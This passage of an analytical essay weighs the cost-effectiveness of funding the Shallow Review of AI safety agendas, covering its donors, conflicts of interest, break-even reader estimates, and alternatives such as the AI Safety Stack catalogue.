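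Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, funded the cheapest version. He wasn't convinced that a great deal had changed since 2023, but he thought there was enough new work to justify an update. He valued such collections mainly for listing the areas worth considering, with key links, and cared less about opinions on which areas matter unless the author had excellent taste. Leech similarly wrote in the pitch that putting all the links in one place was perhaps half the value. If they are right, the cheapest version already provides much of what readers want.

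Other donors gave shorter reasons. Anton Makiievskyi liked the earlier work and wanted to encourage more. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, approved the project because the field changes quickly. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, wrote that the organization planned to recommend $5,000 because the overview was a valuable reference, especially for newcomers. A further $10,000 came later, which Leech said would partly fund the 2025 edition.

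The total is unclear from the public comments. Putz wrote that the project had raised about $10,000 before Open Philanthropy found it, so the known sums come to about $25,000. But Leech had already announced that a private donor would cover the rest of the budget, and the later $10,000 may be that donor's money. If Putz's figure included the pledge, the total is nearer $15,000.

Arb Research credits Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) with funding the 2025 edition but doesn't give the amount. At the 2024 rate, spending two hours on each of 70 agendas would cost $14,000. The actual cost was probably higher, because this estimate excludes searching, software and the rounds of expert review.

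### A past author as funder

Leech, who previously received funding for the review, is now funding its next edition. He calls his former coauthors "a highly reliable set of hands". The money probably comes from his regranting budget, since he announced the decision on Manifund and declared a conflict of interest.

He did not state the amount. The grant is missing from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which lists his other grants up to June 2026, so he probably made it in the second half of the year. The listed grants include $97,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, $25,000 for the research organisation PIBBSS and $13,000 for a history of ideas about the future. At 2024 prices, a Shallow Review would cost about as much as the history and far less than the film.

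Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* makes the general case for letting people like Leech choose grants. No grantmaker sees every opportunity, and part-timers with specialised knowledge or personal contacts notice some that a foundation's staff would miss. That argument fits this grant well, because Leech knows what an edition costs, who did the work last time and whether they can be trusted to finish.

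He also started the project, which gives him a reason to think well of it. He says that neither he nor Arb Research is taking any of the money, which deals with the financial conflict. But his reputation is still tied to the series, and that may affect his judgement that newer maps of the field don't replace it. He does have some reason to spend carefully, since any money he spends here can't go to something else.

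The change of funder matters because a grant from the founder adds little evidence of the review's worth. In 2024, several people who hadn't written the review chose to pay for it, which was better evidence than a thank-you in the comments. They weren't complete outsiders, as Nanda's research appears in the review, but they had no stake in whether it continued.

### Would it have appeared anyway?

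The usual argument for funding the Shallow Review is that it is a public good. Anyone can read it for free, and one person reading it doesn't stop others from doing so. A reader who saves half an hour has no reason to send the authors money for a post that is already online. The total benefit to readers could therefore be several times the cost while the authors earn nothing. A donor who pays the authors' wages is in effect paying on the readers' behalf.

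The 2023 edition complicates this argument because it had no donor. A grant should be judged by its counterfactual value, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If the authors would have worked for free, the grant bought very little.

However, one unpaid edition is weak evidence that the team would continue without funding. The list is now about four times as long. When a commenter offered to help with later editions, Leech, posting as technicalities, replied that they would talk "once we've recovered". In 2024 he announced that work had started only when donors had covered the budget. Enthusiasm for unpaid work tends to run out, and it would be surprising if a team of nine could rely on it every year.

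A single donor's contribution is harder to defend. Putz pointed out that the 2024 project would have qualified for Open Philanthropy's call for work that brings people into the field, including training, resources and media. Without Nanda's grant, the authors could have applied there. His grant may mostly have funded the project sooner and left Open Philanthropy a little more money for other work.

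Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 at $409 million. The review's $17,000 price is about 0.004% of that, so it hardly matters to a funder of that size. It matters more to small donors. The bulletin also covers grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund that gave $1 million to 33 projects in mid-2026, out of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of them, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. The average grant was about $30,000, so $17,000 could have covered more than half of another one.

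It is also unclear how much accuracy the higher prices buy. Nanda expected the $8,000 version to have more errors than the more expensive ones, but he thought that commenters would find most of them and that the more expensive versions would have errors too. The 2025 edition partly supports his view. The team spent about twice as long on each entry as in 2024 and still published invented paper titles. An automatic link check would have cost much less than the $5,000 difference between the two cheapest versions. Extra hours improve accuracy only if someone spends them on checking, and it is tempting to spend them on a longer list.

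### A break-even sum

The hypothetical calculation below estimates how many people the review would have to help to be worth its price. It assumes that a reader's time is worth $50 an hour and that each reader who benefits saves half an hour of searching.

| Version in the 2024 pitch | Price | Hours readers must save | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick update | $8,000 | 160 | 320 |
| More checking and commentary | $13,000 | 260 | 520 |
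| Academic section and policy report | $17,000 | 340 | 680 |

The cheapest version only has to save researchers 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, to be worth funding. A single researcher could save that much by learning in time that somebody had already tried her idea. It would also be enough for 320 readers to save half an hour each, and that many readers looks plausible for a post that people recommend to newcomers. But nobody has published the traffic figures. Nanda wrote only that Leech had convinced him the 2023 post got enough visits to be worth updating, and we don't know how much time those visits saved.

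The top version is harder to justify. To be worth the additional $9,000, it would need another 360 readers, or the original 320 would each have to save another 34 minutes. I doubt that a section on academics would save most newcomers that much time.

The assumption about time saved is also generous, because readers could use other sources. The Shallow Review's *Methodology* page lists 18 other reviews and taxonomies, including surveys, funding guides and reading lists. If one of those would have saved a reader half as much time, the review saves that reader only 15 extra minutes, and the $8,000 version needs 640 readers to break even.

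Mistakes also raise the number of readers needed. If one reader in 20 loses two hours to a false lead, such as a paper that doesn't exist or a summary that misstates what a group is doing, the average saving falls from 30 minutes to 24, and the cheapest version needs 400 readers instead of 320. That is still not many, and errors would have to be far more common, or waste far more time, before the time saved failed to justify the cost.

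The review's influence on decisions could easily matter more than the time it saves, for better or worse, but nobody has measured it. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year to employ and the review leads them to an agenda where a year's work is 8% more useful, that gain is worth $8,000. A funder could gain even more by making a slightly better grant, or lose more by taking a blank critiques field as a sign that nobody objects to an agenda.

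### What else the money could buy

The most obvious alternative is to examine fewer agendas thoroughly. One commenter needed about 100 hours for each detailed response. At that rate, covering 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or $700,000 at $100 an hour. Spending two hours on each would take 140 hours, or $14,000.

So $17,000 would buy fewer than two careful critiques. Critiques could still be the better purchase for a funder who is choosing between two agendas and wants to know whether either could work, but they would be useless to a student who doesn't yet know what the agendas are.

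Researchers could also maintain their own entries on a wiki, since they know who works with them and who pays them. But if one person from each of 70 agendas spent an hour on this every three months, it would take 280 hours a year, twice the time that the 2025 authors spent on their entries. A wiki would also still need an editor, because somebody whose project has quietly ended has little reason to log in and report it.

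Leech has considered updating the review continuously instead of once a year. This would help because much of a yearly list is out of date by the time its successor appears, but it would turn an occasional task into a permanent job. Manifund's funder bulletin gives an idea of what that involves. Its November 2026 update has full profiles of only 13 funders, but it tracks grant totals that had changed since October, deadlines that had passed and web pages that had gone dead. Keeping 70 agendas equally current would take much more work, and if the field keeps growing by 20% a year, that work would double in about four years.

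Some readers could use one of the big official surveys instead. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the research itself, from testing systems to designing and verifying them. For a policy official, either is probably a safer place to start than a forum post by non-specialists, so there is less reason to pay extra for a glossy version of the Shallow Review. Both are less useful for finding the handful of people working on a particular idea.

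The review's closest competitor is the AI Safety Stack, a proposed catalogue of safety techniques from the same team. Tomáš Gavenčiak, who led the review's 2025 edition, is building it. The catalogue would be more detailed than the review, because an agenda such as interpretability can contain many techniques. The prototype has about 300 techniques and 2,000 sources. Gavenčiak's team estimates that 30,000 documents would cover more than 90% of the relevant public information.

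The catalogue would label each piece of information by the kind of evidence behind it, such as a measurement, a company's own claim or a guess. It would also record what the team looked for and failed to find, so readers would know what an empty field means. The main risk is that AI companies don't disclose which techniques they use. In that case the catalogue would show which techniques are available, but not which ones protect the models people use.

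Manifund lists a $50,000 grant to the project from grantmaking.ai. By the same hypothetical calculation as before, the project would have to save 2,000 readers half an hour each to justify the grant. About 80% of the budget is for salaries, covering roughly three months of full-time work and at least six months of updates. The team also expects the catalogue to supply data for the 2026 Shallow Review, so part of the money may support both.

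The people involved overlap here as well. Leech is an unpaid adviser to the Stack, and *Find funding fast* lists him as one of grantmaking.ai's three initial reviewers. Makiievskyi, who supported the 2024 Shallow Review, funded the round. The applicants declared Leech's conflict of interest. According to comments on Manifund, he recommended six other grants from the same account, but none of those comments concerns the Stack. Nothing here suggests that anyone behaved badly, but the overlap means that the Stack's grant and the Shallow Review's new funding are not independent judgments that mapping the field is worth funding.

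AI could make all of this much cheaper. The Stack's team has budgeted about $5,000 for running language models. That would be about 17 cents per document if it covered all 30,000, whereas ten minutes of a person's time at $50 an hour costs more than $8. Leech accepts that anyone can now produce a map of the field with AI, but he expects that his former coauthors will have to rethink the categories by hand again, because the AI taxonomies they tried in 2025 were so poor.

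That experiment is now a year old, and there is some newer evidence from a related task. In 2026 a Manifund employee asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent, to rank the platform's past regrants by how well they had turned out. Manifund thought it did a pretty good job and used six of its top eight in a published list of successes. This doesn't refute Leech, because ranking grants already on record is easier than deciding how to divide up a research field. But rerunning the 2025 test with a current model would cost very little compared with another edition, and Leech thinks it is worth checking.
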